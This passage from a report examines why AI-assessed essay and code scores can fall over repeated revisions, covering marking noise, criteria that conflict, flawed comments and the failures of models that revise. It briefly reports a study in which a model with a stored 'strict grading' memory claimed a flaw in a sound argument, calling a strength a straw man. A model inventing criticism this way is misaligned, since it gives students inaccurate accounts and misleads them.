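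Newer models have not removed the variation. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the best weighted kappa for any model or combination of models was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers are also an imperfect standard. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on British psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers on compulsory courses ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

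Agreement was better on the two exams. The correlation between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the human markers was between 0.92 and 0.97 on the four Belgian maths papers, and some of the largest disagreements came from human errors, such as clicking the wrong box. AlGhamdi reports a correlation of 0.97 on 20 papers, but only after the instructor had compared the two sets of marks and corrected 19 of the 440 entries. Eight of the corrections raised a human mark to match Claude's and seven overrode Claude's, so the original marks agreed somewhat less closely.

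AI assessors also differ in whether they mark higher or lower than people on average, so there is no general rule that they are generous. Times Higher Education reported higher AI marks, probably from a study by Cardiff University and the University of Melbourne in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. Sina's *卡迪夫大学新研究：AI尚无法像人类教师一样可靠地批改作业* (2026) describes that study. The link between the two reports is an inference from their matching subject and their publication two days apart. Claude Code also marked higher than the instructor in AlGhamdi's study. But all three models in the study by Corsi and colleagues marked lower than people on average at every university, as did eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve models on the Brazilian essays.

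A more serious problem for a student revising an essay is that AI marks can bunch in the middle of the scale. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models in the British study put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The models marked first-class work about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high.

Those figures compare different students' assignments, not drafts by one student, and some of the narrowing comes from imperfect agreement about which assignments were better. But if an assessor narrowed the gap between drafts by the same proportion, a revision worth 10 points to a human marker would raise the expected score by only about 2.7. With a σ of 3, the chance of the student seeing a lower score after the revision would rise from 1% to 26%.

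### How large a fall can noise explain?

If a draft's quality and the assessor's bias stay the same and marking errors are normally distributed, the second mark will be lower than the first by more than 1.96 × σ√2, or about 2.8σ, one time in 40. The table applies this limit to the repeat-marking results, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Study | Assessor and work | σ | Chance that a true 2-point gain looks like a fall | Fall that noise exceeds 1 time in 40 |
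|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, psychology assignments | 0.7 | 3% | 2 points |
| Schaus and Ronval | Gemini 3.8 Flash, geometry exam | 2.0 | 24% | 6 points |
| AlGhamdi | Claude Code, computer graphics exam | 3.5 | 34% | 10 points |
| Sunkavalli | Twelve models, Brazilian essays | 4.3 | 37% | 12 points |

The last row averages twelve models, some of which mark more consistently than others. For assessors whose marks usually repeat exactly but occasionally jump, small falls will be rarer than the table suggests and large ones probably more common. A mark from GPT-5.4 could not fall by exactly two points where the allowed marks are three apart.

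By this standard, noise could easily explain a fall of two or three points from most of these assessors. It could also explain one student's five-point drop in *The Brand War* if GPT-4.1 was about as noisy as the assessors in the lower three rows. A 15-point fall would be surprising from any of them if the model and prompt had stayed the same. However, the limit applies to a single student picked in advance. In a class of 40 whose essays were no better or worse than before, about one student's score would be expected to fall by more than the limit.

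Noise also can't explain a clear fall in the average of a large group. For n students, the noise in the average change is σ√2/√n, which is only 0.6 points for 100 students even with a σ of 4.3. If their average drops by three points, the cause is something other than noise, such as a change in the model version or the writing.

Noise also doesn't build up from draft to draft. The tenth score has a new error, so the noise in the difference between the first and tenth scores is still σ√2. A long decline is therefore better evidence of a real change than a single fall. If σ is 3 and five drafts are equally good, a straight line fitted to their scores will typically slope up or down by about one point per draft by chance. Over ten drafts, the typical slope is only a third of a point. Bad luck could therefore explain a student losing a point per draft over five drafts, but almost certainly not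 over ten.

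## Why can following sound suggestions lower the total mark?

The total mark can fall even when there is no marking noise and the reviser carries out every suggestion exactly. A comment usually concerns one feature of the work, while the total depends on many, so an edit that fixes one feature can damage another. Comments may also have little to do with what raises the score, and the assessor keeps making them when there is little left to fix. Most of the evidence comes from AI reviewers of research papers and language models revising code, with very little from students' essays.

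### When fixing one criterion damages another

In an invented example, an essay is marked out of ten on each of two criteria. It scores 6 for Development (how fully it supports its points) and 8 for Concision, for a total of 14. Development is the weaker criterion, so the assessor recommends more evidence. The student adds two good examples, which raise Development to 8 but make the essay long-winded, so Concision drops to 5 and the total falls to 13. Concision is now the weaker criterion, so the assessor recommends cutting. The student removes the examples, and the scores return to 6 and 8.

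The assessor correctly identifies the weaker criterion each time, and the student follows its suggestion, but the total alternates between 14 and 13 for as long as the student continues. An assessor given only the current draft cannot detect that its new suggestion reverses its previous one.

Changing the weights would not stop the cycle. If Development counted double, adding evidence would raise the total from 20 to 21, and cutting it would bring the total back to 20. For any assessor that always gives the same text the same score, undoing an edit reverses its effect on the total. So unless the total stays the same, one of the two edits must lower it.

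The weakest criterion is not necessarily the one where an edit would gain the most overall. If x_k is the mark for criterion k and w_k is its weight, an edit changes the total by

Δs = Σ_k w_k Δx_k

and a comment on one criterion deals with only one term of that sum. With equal weights, adding the examples was worth +2 for Development and −3 for Concision. A different edit might have avoided the conflict. Replacing a weak example with a strong one of the same length, for instance, might have given 7 and 8. Edits like that are easy to find in a rough draft, but they become scarcer as the essay improves, so conflict between criteria is probably more of a problem in later cycles.

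Suppose there is also a third criterion, Voice, for how distinctive the writing is. It starts at 8 and loses half a mark with every edit, because each edit replaces some of the student's own phrasing with more ordinary wording.

| Draft | Last edit | Development | Concision | Voice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| 2 | Added evidence | 8 | 5 | 7.5 | 20.5 |
| 3 | Cut evidence | 6 | 8 | 7 | 21 |
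| 4 | Added evidence | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | Cut evidence | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

The total still swings, but it now also drifts downwards. The assessor does not mention Voice in its comments on the first four drafts, because another criterion is always weaker. On the fifth draft, Voice ties with Development as the weakest. If the assessor picks Development again, Voice does not become the single weakest criterion until the seventh draft, by which time it has lost three marks.

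Nobody seems to have measured how often improving one criterion worsens another over several drafts of a student's essay. The nearest case is that of the *eRevise+RF* pupils who had been told to be more specific, whose evidence became less complete. The evidence from programming is much better, because researchers can ask a model to improve one quality of a program and then check the others.

### A criterion nobody checks can decay

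Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten programs in C and Java that had passed security checks by experts and automated tools. In separate runs, they asked GPT-4o to make the code faster, add features, make the code more secure, or simply make it better. Each run had ten rounds, and each round after the first started from the previous round's output. No person edited the code between rounds.

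The average number of security flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Critical vulnerabilities, the most serious kind, rose by 37.6% after five rounds. That figure appears only in the abstract, without the counts behind it. The original programs had no known vulnerabilities, so the increase must be measured from an early round.

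One program shows the same kind of conflict as the invented essay. It began with safe memory management, including checks that stop it from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved. These checks take time to run. When the researchers asked for faster code, GPT-4o removed the checks in the first round, and by the tenth it had written code at risk of the errors they prevent.

Naming the neglected criterion helped only partly. Requests for speed led to 37 critical vulnerabilities, while requests for security led to 7. But only 27% of the rounds that asked for better security produced a net improvement. Most of those rounds came early, and new flaws later outweighed their gains.

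Newer models do better than GPT-4o. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 96 ten-round sequences for each of three models, using an automated scanner to count serious vulnerabilities before and after. The count rose in 10.5% of sequences for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and the average change was close to zero for all three. With these models, repeated revision only occasionally led to decay of the kind a scanner can detect.

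A scanner looks for known patterns of bad code, however, so it can miss the removal of a safeguard. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a request to "simplify the code" led the model to delete a function that checked users' input, and the scanner found nothing wrong. The researchers also tried rejecting every revision that added a problem the scanner could detect. The scanner's count then never rose, but in 20.8% of sequences a separate AI reviewer found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start, compared with 12.5% without any check on revisions. If each method ran on 96 sequences, as the percentages imply, the difference is eight sequences and could be due to chance.

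Researchers rarely check whether improving one quality harms another. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. It also describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most cases the code became wordier and its structure got worse. Instructions about quality made the initial code better but did not slow the decline.

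Neglecting a criterion lowers the mark only if that criterion counts towards it. Voice counted in the invented essay, so the student saw the total drop. If a criterion affects neither the assessor's comments nor its score, the work can get worse while the score stays the same or rises (score inflation).

### Comments that do not lead to a higher score

The equation for Δs assumes that the assessor marks each criterion and adds up the results. A language model that writes a total directly has no stated weights, and may in effect weight a criterion heavily, lightly or not at all, regardless of the rubric. Improving the essay on that criterion may therefore not change the score.

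Huang and colleagues' study of 25 small models gives some evidence of this. Pushing a model's internal activity along the direction for a criterion raised the score for five of the six criteria, most strongly for spelling and punctuation. Argument relevance had no detectable effect. If an assessor worked like these models, a student might gain marks by correcting some commas but none by following sound advice to make an argument more relevant.

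This does not show that the same happens with real essays, because the researchers changed the models' activity rather than the text, and they estimated the direction for argument relevance from only 12 pairs of essays. Still, their result for the shared control of the score was similar in the seven models that agreed best with human raters, so choosing an assessor that agrees with teachers might not avoid the problem.

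*FeedEval* tests the link by having models revise essays and measuring how much their scores improve. GPT-5.1 wrote eight alternative comments on each criterion for each essay. Three small models trained for the task then picked the best and worst comments based on how specific, helpful and accurate they were. Two very small language models revised the essays using either the best or the worst comments, and a separate scoring model marked the revisions.

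Essays improved more with the best comments than with the worst. Education experts compared 300 pairs of revisions and preferred the one based on the best comments 70.3% of the time. One model can therefore give both useful and much less useful advice about the same essay, and a student who asks only once may get either.

For Organization, however, even the best comments produced only marginal gains. The researchers attribute this to the rubric, which describes the levels of that criterion too broadly to give the comments much to draw on. GPT-5.1 was also poor at judging its own comments. The comments it picked as the best of its eight did not reliably lead to larger gains than those it picked as the worst. It agreed with the experts on which of two comments was more helpful at most 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

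For half of the essays, the comment that GPT-5.1 wrote from the rubric alone was more helpful than those it wrote with a human's score, but it was the most accurate for only 9%. A comment was accurate if it matched the rubric's description of the level the essay had reached. So a comment can be practical and easy to act on without identifying why the essay lost marks. These ratings come from *FeedEval*'s own trained judges, though experts agreed with those judges more than 80% of the time.

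*FeedEval* compares average gains, so it doesn't measure how often a good comment lowered a score. The revisers were also far weaker writers than most students, and some of the gains may be missing because they couldn't use the advice.

### An assessor asked for improvements will usually find some

The 2024 models that Wang and colleagues tested found at least one problem every time they commented. Newer models do much the same with research papers, which have usually been through many more drafts than a student's essay. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review 1,000 papers submitted to two leading machine learning conferences. For three of the models, the average number of weaknesses per review was:

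| Reviewer | Papers the conference accepted | Papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.24 | 5.93 |
| GPT-5 | 9.78 | 10.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.30 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.04 | 6.83 |

GPT-5 listed nearly ten weaknesses in papers that were good enough to publish, only about one fewer than in papers that were not. Human reviewers also criticise accepted papers, and the difference between their counts for accepted and rejected papers is about as small. DeepSeek and Qwen listed almost the same number for both groups. The models also tended to rate papers higher than the human reviewers did, so a long list of weaknesses did not mean a low score.

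Most of the weaknesses the models pointed out were probably real. In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) collected the criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 600 papers and had another model check each criticism against the paper. Reviewer2, the most thorough of five AI reviewing systems, caught 64% of the confirmed serious flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. The checking model judged about 3.6% of Reviewer2's criticisms invalid, but it erred towards accepting criticisms, so the true figure is probably higher. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with a single prompt, caught 69% on a smaller set of 60 papers.

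Phan and colleagues also compared reviews of accepted and rejected papers. Human reviews caught a larger share of the serious flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the AI systems' shares did not differ significantly. Part of the human difference arises because those same reviews helped decide which papers the conferences accepted. Even so, the AI systems seem to have searched accepted papers about as thoroughly as rejected ones.

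If every piece of work has some faults, an assessor that is good at finding them will never run out of sound suggestions. Following them all can lower the mark because the faults get smaller while the side effects of editing do not. Suppose the first edit adds 2 marks, each later edit adds half as much as the one before, and every edit takes half a mark off Voice. The net changes are +1.5, +0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.375. All five edits fix a real fault, but the total stops rising after the second and starts to fall at the fourth.

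Some criticism is also wrong, which is easiest to show with code because researchers can know that a program is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models rejecting correct programs for breaking requirements that were not in the task, or for failing to handle unusual inputs that it never mentioned. Stock criticisms are another problem. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted the weaknesses in reviews of research papers into 14 themes and found that one, too little comparison with existing methods, was particularly common in the AI reviews.

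In a 2024 article for Inside Higher Ed, a university writing teacher described a similar problem after testing several chatbots on student papers. The chatbots gave much the same feedback whatever the quality of the paper, and they recommended more examples or statistics in papers that didn't need them. In one essay the main points did not support the thesis, and none of the chatbots noticed until the teacher told them there was a problem of that kind. Those models are long out of date, so the article is better evidence of how old the complaint is than of how current assessors behave.

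The wording of the request can guarantee criticism. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a procedure for making a model's answers more reliable, in which the model drafts an answer, identifies exactly three flaws and then revises. Requiring exactly three flaws stops the model from replying that everything is fine, but it also means that a flawless draft and every draft after it would each get three criticisms.

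An old request can have this effect long after the student has forgotten it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examines AI agents that keep notes on what users have told them. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 read a sound business argument with a note in its memory that the student had once asked for strict grading. It asserted a flaw in the argument in ten out of ten tests with such a note, and in none of ten without one. Without a note, the model praised the writer for rejecting a false choice between keeping existing customers and finding new ones, but with the note it called the same passage a straw man. A student who acted on the straw man comment would have removed something that the same model counted as a strength when it had no note. The example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

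### Some lost marks cannot be won back by revising

An assessor may mark work down for something that no reasonable revision would change, such as its subject. The fullest evidence comes from *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of academic publishing that now uses models from 2026. It is one of the few experiments in which an AI assessor marks the same work over several cycles, though a language model does all the revising.

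The simulation began with 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 100 papers that language models wrote on matching topics. The AI-written papers reported predicted results, because running the experiments would have cost too much. GPT-5.5 simulated the reviewers and authors. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, read a reply from the authors and scored the paper again, and a senior reviewer added a seventh score. If the seven scores averaged 6 or more, the paper was accepted. Otherwise a language model revised it in line with the reviews and resubmitted it, for up to six rounds in all.

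In a separate check on 100 papers, GPT-5.5's scores predicted the conference's real decision 80% of the time and correlated with human reviewers' scores at 0.53. The researchers also repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One revision raised the average score of low-scoring papers with all three models:

| Reviewer | Human-written papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
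| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 to 5.29 | 5.37 to 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.21 to 5.47 | 5.73 to 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.77 to 6.04 | 5.65 to 5.92 |

These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers revised only papers that had scored low, so regression to the mean would have raised their scores a little on a second review even without revision. The researchers did not review any unrevised papers a second time, so they could not measure this effect.

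Luck does not seem to explain the whole rise in scores. Regression to the mean pulls a group towards the overall average but not past it, and the revised AI-written papers ended slightly above the average for all AI-written papers with each of the three models. At least in this simulation, following an AI assessor's comments usually raised the score it gave.

Li and colleagues also had people check whether the revisions dealt with the reviewers' complaints. For 22 papers, they listed the issues that appeared in the reviews of the original but not in the reviews of the revision. They set aside 56 issues that needed new experiments or figures and so could not be fixed by rewriting. Of the other 174, the revisions had addressed 81, or 47%.

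The researchers treat this as support for the higher scores. It also shows that the comments followed the text only loosely, since 149 of the 230 issues that had disappeared from the reviews were still in the paper, including the 56 that no rewriting could have fixed. GPT-5 sorted the issues and may have missed some complaints that came back in different words. But a student in the same position would be wrong to assume that a problem has been fixed because the reviews no longer mention it.

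#### Style and length

The reviewing models' scores also depended on style. AI-written papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human-written ones on the same topics, depending on the reviewer. When a language model polished 40% of the text of the human-written papers without changing their content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as large a gain as from a full revision. A writer who fixes every fault in the content but keeps their own style would still miss that gain.

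Human readers did not share this preference in the 15 pairs of papers where it was strongest. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science compared these pairs without knowing who or what had written the papers. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The researchers had removed the figures and references, which may have hurt the human-written papers more. But the models were most likely to be wrong on these pairs, so the result confirms that their preference can be mistaken, but not that people would prefer the human-written papers in general.

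Comments and scores may also conflict over length. In the sample reviews Li and colleagues published, the simulated reviewers repeatedly asked for fuller explanations and deeper analysis, yet longer papers tended to score slightly lower (correlation −0.19). The correlation appears to cover both groups of papers, and the AI-written ones were both shorter and higher-scoring, so the models may have given higher scores for the AI style rather than the shorter length.

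#### Papers about limitations and risks

Some human-written papers still scored low after the sixth round. Most of them were about the limitations or risks of AI, such as studies of bias or of how models fail. Their average scores were:

| Draft | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.60 | 5.70 |
| 1st revision | 4.85 | 5.80 | 5.70 |
| 2nd revision | 4.75 | 5.70 | 5.80 |
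| 3rd revision | 4.85 | 5.40 | 6.05 |
| 4th revision | 4.80 | 5.60 | 6.10 |
| 5th revision | 4.75 | 5.15 | 5.75 |

After five rounds of revision guided by the assessor's comments, two of the three models gave these papers a lower score, as a student might fear. But here selection biases the result downward. The researchers chose these papers because their scores had stayed low, and a paper whose score rose to 6 would have left the simulation. The group therefore contains the papers that did worst, including any that were unlucky in the last rounds.

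This could explain all of GPT-5.5's decline. Suppose a set of equally good papers never changes, and the marking noise is 0.2 points. The quarter with the lowest final scores will appear to have fallen by about 0.25 points on average, as much as GPT-5.5's average fell.

The selection probably depended on GPT-5.5's scores, and if so, the other two models give a somewhat fairer picture. Gemini's average rose above 6 for two rounds but ended almost where it began. DeepSeek's was unchanged after four revisions, then dropped by 0.45 in the fifth. The table is weak evidence that revision lowered these papers' scores, but better evidence that five revisions brought them no lasting gain, whereas a single revision raised the other averages by more than a quarter of a point.

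Li and colleagues then tested whether a paper's subject itself lowered its score. They paired each paper about limitations with one that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. The papers about limitations scored lower with all three models, by 0.475 points with GPT-5.5 and Gemini and by 0.313 with DeepSeek. If these were the same papers whose scores had stayed low throughout, the selection exaggerates this gap too. But ICLR's reviewers had given them average scores of 4.5 to 6.5, and the conference had accepted several.

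The cause may be tone rather than subject. Among human-written papers, those with more words such as "risk", "failure" and "bias" in the abstract tended to score lower. AI-written papers stayed upbeat whatever their subject, and among them, those with more of these words tended to score higher. A writer could adopt a more positive tone, but could not turn a study of how a system fails into a proposal for a better system without making it a different study. A student with an assigned topic, or a thesis they believe, has the same problem.

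A fixed penalty of this kind can't lower the total from one draft to the next by itself, because it affects every draft equally. But the student may keep revising to win those marks back. No edit can recover them, and each one may lower the mark on another criterion.

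## What goes wrong when a suggestion is carried out?

Students often carry out a suggestion only partly or not at all, and they act on wrong criticism at least as readily as on correct criticism. A language model revising a draft can change too much, change too little, or return to one of its earlier drafts. The strongest current models rarely fail in these ways when a computer can check the result, but no such check exists for an essay.

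### Which comments students act on

A student who resubmits without changing anything can't have made the essay worse, so any drop in the score comes from the marking. According to *Feedback from generative AI* (2025), earlier research found that between 20% and 71% of students do not revise after feedback. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared three ways of providing feedback and found an average of 0.87 revisions per piece of work when the comments were built into the revising process, 0.46 when students simply received them, and 0.01 when students had to ask for help. The median was zero in all three.

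Those who do revise act on only some of the suggestions. AlphaGalileo's *New Study Reveals Why Students Reject ChatGPT Feedback in Academic Writing* describes 45 undergraduates, writing in a second language, who rejected 45.9% of ChatGPT's comments on their essays. It gives rejection rates of 58.7% for comments on content and 41.3% for comments on form. Those two figures add up to 100%, so they may be shares of the rejected comments rather than rejection rates. In *How Do Biology Undergraduates Use AI-enabled Feedback to Revise Scientific Writing?*, two student teams each addressed about half of the comments on their research proposals.

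*Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher uptake in 28,977 pairs of drafts from 120 schools. Pupils adopted 84.7% of the language model's suggestions and 91.9% of those that teachers had rewritten or added. But teachers had screened all the feedback, and the data include only pupils who resubmitted. The researchers' software counted a suggestion as adopted if the revised sentences were close enough to it in meaning, so a clumsy attempt counted as much as a good one.

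Carrying out only part of a suggestion can do more harm than ignoring it. Suppose the suggestion is to raise an objection and answer it, but the student only raises it. The essay now contains an unanswered argument against its own thesis. The uptake figures don't show how often this happens, or how often students misunderstand a suggestion.

Pupils may also take a suggestion too far. In the school study, among the quarter of pupils whose first drafts had the most developed language, those who added more varied sentence structures or a wider spread of ideas tended to gain fewer marks. Among weaker writers, the same changes went with larger gains. These are correlations, so something else about the revisions may explain them.

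### False criticism and false praise

Some of the comments students act on are wrong. In the Estonian course that Karjus and colleagues studied, reports that the AI had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% on one assignment. Students only report the mistakes they notice, so the best evidence on how they respond to mistaken feedback comes from a study in which researchers checked the feedback themselves.

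Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, studied American eighth-graders who wrote essays on the physics of a roller coaster. A program called PyrEval compared each sentence with six key ideas and reported which ideas were present. PyrEval is not a language model of the kind that writes comments, but its reports served the same purpose. The researchers checked 360 of its judgements on 60 first drafts and found 91 errors, or 25%. They then looked at whether the students had revised the ideas in question:

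| PyrEval's report | The essay | Cases | Student revised that idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea missing | Idea missing | 81 | 58 (72%) |
| Idea missing | Idea present (false criticism) | 24 | 22 (92%) |
| Idea present | Idea missing (false praise) | 67 | 15 (22%) |

The first row comes from subtracting the false criticisms from the totals for all ideas that PyrEval reported missing. Students acted on nearly every false criticism, even though they knew the feedback might be inaccurate and their chart showed how confident PyrEval was about each idea. Perhaps restating an idea you already understand is easier than supplying a missing one.

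When a student acts on a false criticism, the change may only add repetition, but it can also replace a correct explanation with a wrong one and so lose marks. Dey and colleagues did not test how often either happened.

False praise leaves a gap in the essay that students have little reason to look for. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research that found negative effects from telling students a wrong answer was right, because students found such errors harder to detect. False praise can also lead to a lower score later, even though it can't make the next draft worse. If an assessor wrongly credits an idea in one draft and correctly reports it missing in the next, the student loses marks for a passage that may not have changed.

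*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) studied mistakes that were planted deliberately, unlike PyrEval's, which were accidental. GPT-4.1 wrote eight suggestions for each student's research proposal in a university data science course, four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended an irrelevant data source, misinterpreted the possible results, and put the hypothesis in the wrong place for a proposal. The screen warned that AI content can include mistakes.

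Students who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones, and 31% of these students accepted all eight suggestions. Those who accepted everything took a median of 53 seconds to decide, while the rest took about two minutes. A second group, assigned at random, had to write a reason for each decision. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones.

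Students often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with a general rule, such as "extra evidence always nice". A student who applies that rule to every comment will add fictitious references as willingly as real ones. Students who rejected the misinterpretation of results usually identified the error, but those who rejected the irrelevant data or the misplaced hypothesis often wrote only that the change was unnecessary.

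Each student received four sound and four flawed suggestions. The first group accepted about 3.2 of the sound ones and 2.6 of the flawed ones per student, so 45% of the changes they requested were bad. In the group that wrote reasons, the figure was 32%. The students' judgement therefore stopped only some of the bad advice. However, ordinary feedback contains far fewer flawed suggestions, and the experiment did not measure the effect on students' marks.

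### When a language model makes the changes

In that experiment, the student only chose the suggestions, and a language model then rewrote the proposal. Testing how well a model does the rewriting requires feedback that is never wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained such feedback in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by setting requirements that a computer can check.

Each of 19 models wrote a text, a program listed every demand the text failed to meet, and the model revised it, up to eight times. The same program decided whether the text had succeeded, and the run ended as soon as it did. There were 480 cases in each of three families:

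- **Exact length:** the text must have exactly the requested number of words, between 10 and 500, and include certain words or phrases.
- **Word placement:** given words must appear in the text, occupy particular positions or end particular sentences.
- **Sentence limits:** the text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a range of lengths.

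For a text that was too long, the feedback gave the current word count, the target, the number of words to delete and any required phrases that were missing. The share of cases in which a selection of the models succeeded was:

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, within 8 revisions | Word placement, within 8 | Sentence limits, within 8 | Mean of the three final rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
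| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.9% | 9.6% | 35.4% | 69.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The top and bottom rows show the best and worst of all 19 models. Even GPT-5.6 Sol often needed several attempts to reach an exact length. It had succeeded in 32% of cases after one revision and in 96% after four.

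When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same 240 drafts, all written by Qwen, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Better first drafts therefore do not explain the gaps between models in revision success. Size and age are also poor guides to how well a model revises, since Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024.

### Too much, too little or nothing

Word counts make it possible to measure how far each edit misses. Let d be the number of words by which a draft is too long, so that the feedback asks for a change of −d. If a reviser always makes k times the requested change, the new error is

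d′ = (1 − k)d

With k = 0.5, a text that is 40 words too long is 20 words too long after one edit and 10 after two. This is under-correction, and the error shrinks slowly. With k = 1.5, the same text becomes 20 words too short, then 10 too long, so each edit overshoots, but the length still approaches the target. If k is more than 2, each edit enlarges the error. With k = 2.5, the text becomes 60 words too short, then 90 too long.

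Real models are less regular than this. Jiang and colleagues gave each model the same 48 texts and asked it to lengthen or shorten them by 1 to 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, left it unchanged 6% of the time and went the wrong way 4% of the time. Yet 21% of its edits left the text further from the target length than before. Since only 4% went the wrong way, about 17% must have gone in the right direction but overshot the target by more than the original error.

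Qwen3 8B increased the error less often, in 14% of edits, but half the time it did not change the word count. The larger Qwen3 32B could delete too many words when asked to cut and add too few when asked to expand.

Llama was still far more successful over eight revisions. A reviser has to change the length to reach the target, so one that overshoots may still get there eventually. The run also ended as soon as the text succeeded, so a lucky hit counted and no later edit could undo it.

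The seven models accessed through online services failed 650 exact-length runs. In 90.2% of these, the final draft was at least as close to the target length as any earlier draft, so most of the failures were stalls, with no lasting decline.

### Failed runs return to earlier drafts

Many of the stalled runs repeated themselves word for word:

| | Exact length | Word placement | Sentence limits |
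|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, all 19 models | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |
| Repeated an earlier draft exactly | 84.8% | 78.7% | 90.2% |
| Ended with three identical drafts | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Ended in a cycle of two to four drafts | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |

Getting stuck on one text was several times more common than cycling between texts. The researchers ran 12 of the models without random sampling, so exact repeats are probably rarer in everyday use.

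Among exact-length runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after allowing for how far they were from the target. More revisions rarely helped. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

One possible cause is that the conversation fills up with old drafts and feedback. To test this, the researchers took exact-length runs that had begun to repeat and deleted the earlier dialogue, keeping only the current draft and its feedback. This made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for another small model, GLM-4 9B. The final success rate rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

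The results for three other small models on the other tasks were mixed. Deleting the dialogue changed the chance of producing a new draft by −61 to +36 points, depending on the model and task, and usually made little difference to final success. Part of the reason is that some runs had repeated their first draft, so deleting the dialogue recreated the prompt that had led to the repetition.

### Errors in an earlier draft affect later ones

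Even after the dialogue is deleted, the current draft remains in the prompt and can influence the model. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with a wrong solution that the model had to check before writing its own. The wrong solution typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, an effect the researchers call contextual drag.

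The effect was much weaker in the strongest models tested, which were given only mathematics problems. On average across four sets of competition problems, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96% to 94%. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 51% to 18%.

On most tasks, the effect persisted even when the solution was labelled as wrong. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new answers were structurally closer to the wrong solution than answers written from scratch were. A reviser may therefore reproduce much of a draft's reasoning even after correctly identifying the draft as bad.

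Contextual drag makes an answer worse than a fresh attempt would have been, but not necessarily worse than the previous draft. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Accuracy drops from round to round only if the model also replaces correct answers with wrong ones. This happened to GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly refined its own answers. By contrast, taking the most common answer from several independent attempts steadily improved its accuracy.

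Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with six models that are now old. The models answered short questions and then reviewed their answers up to five times, with no outside feedback. When the models wrote their own answers, accuracy rose in the first one or two rounds and then often levelled off or declined, as later revisions increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. When they chose from a list, they rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong. Another language model judged the written answers, so some of the apparent reversals may be due to inconsistent marking.

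A simple calculation shows why early gains can turn into losses. Suppose a share p of the points in a draft are right, and each revision fixes a share g of the wrong ones and spoils a share h of the right ones. The new share is

p′ = p + g(1 − p) − hp

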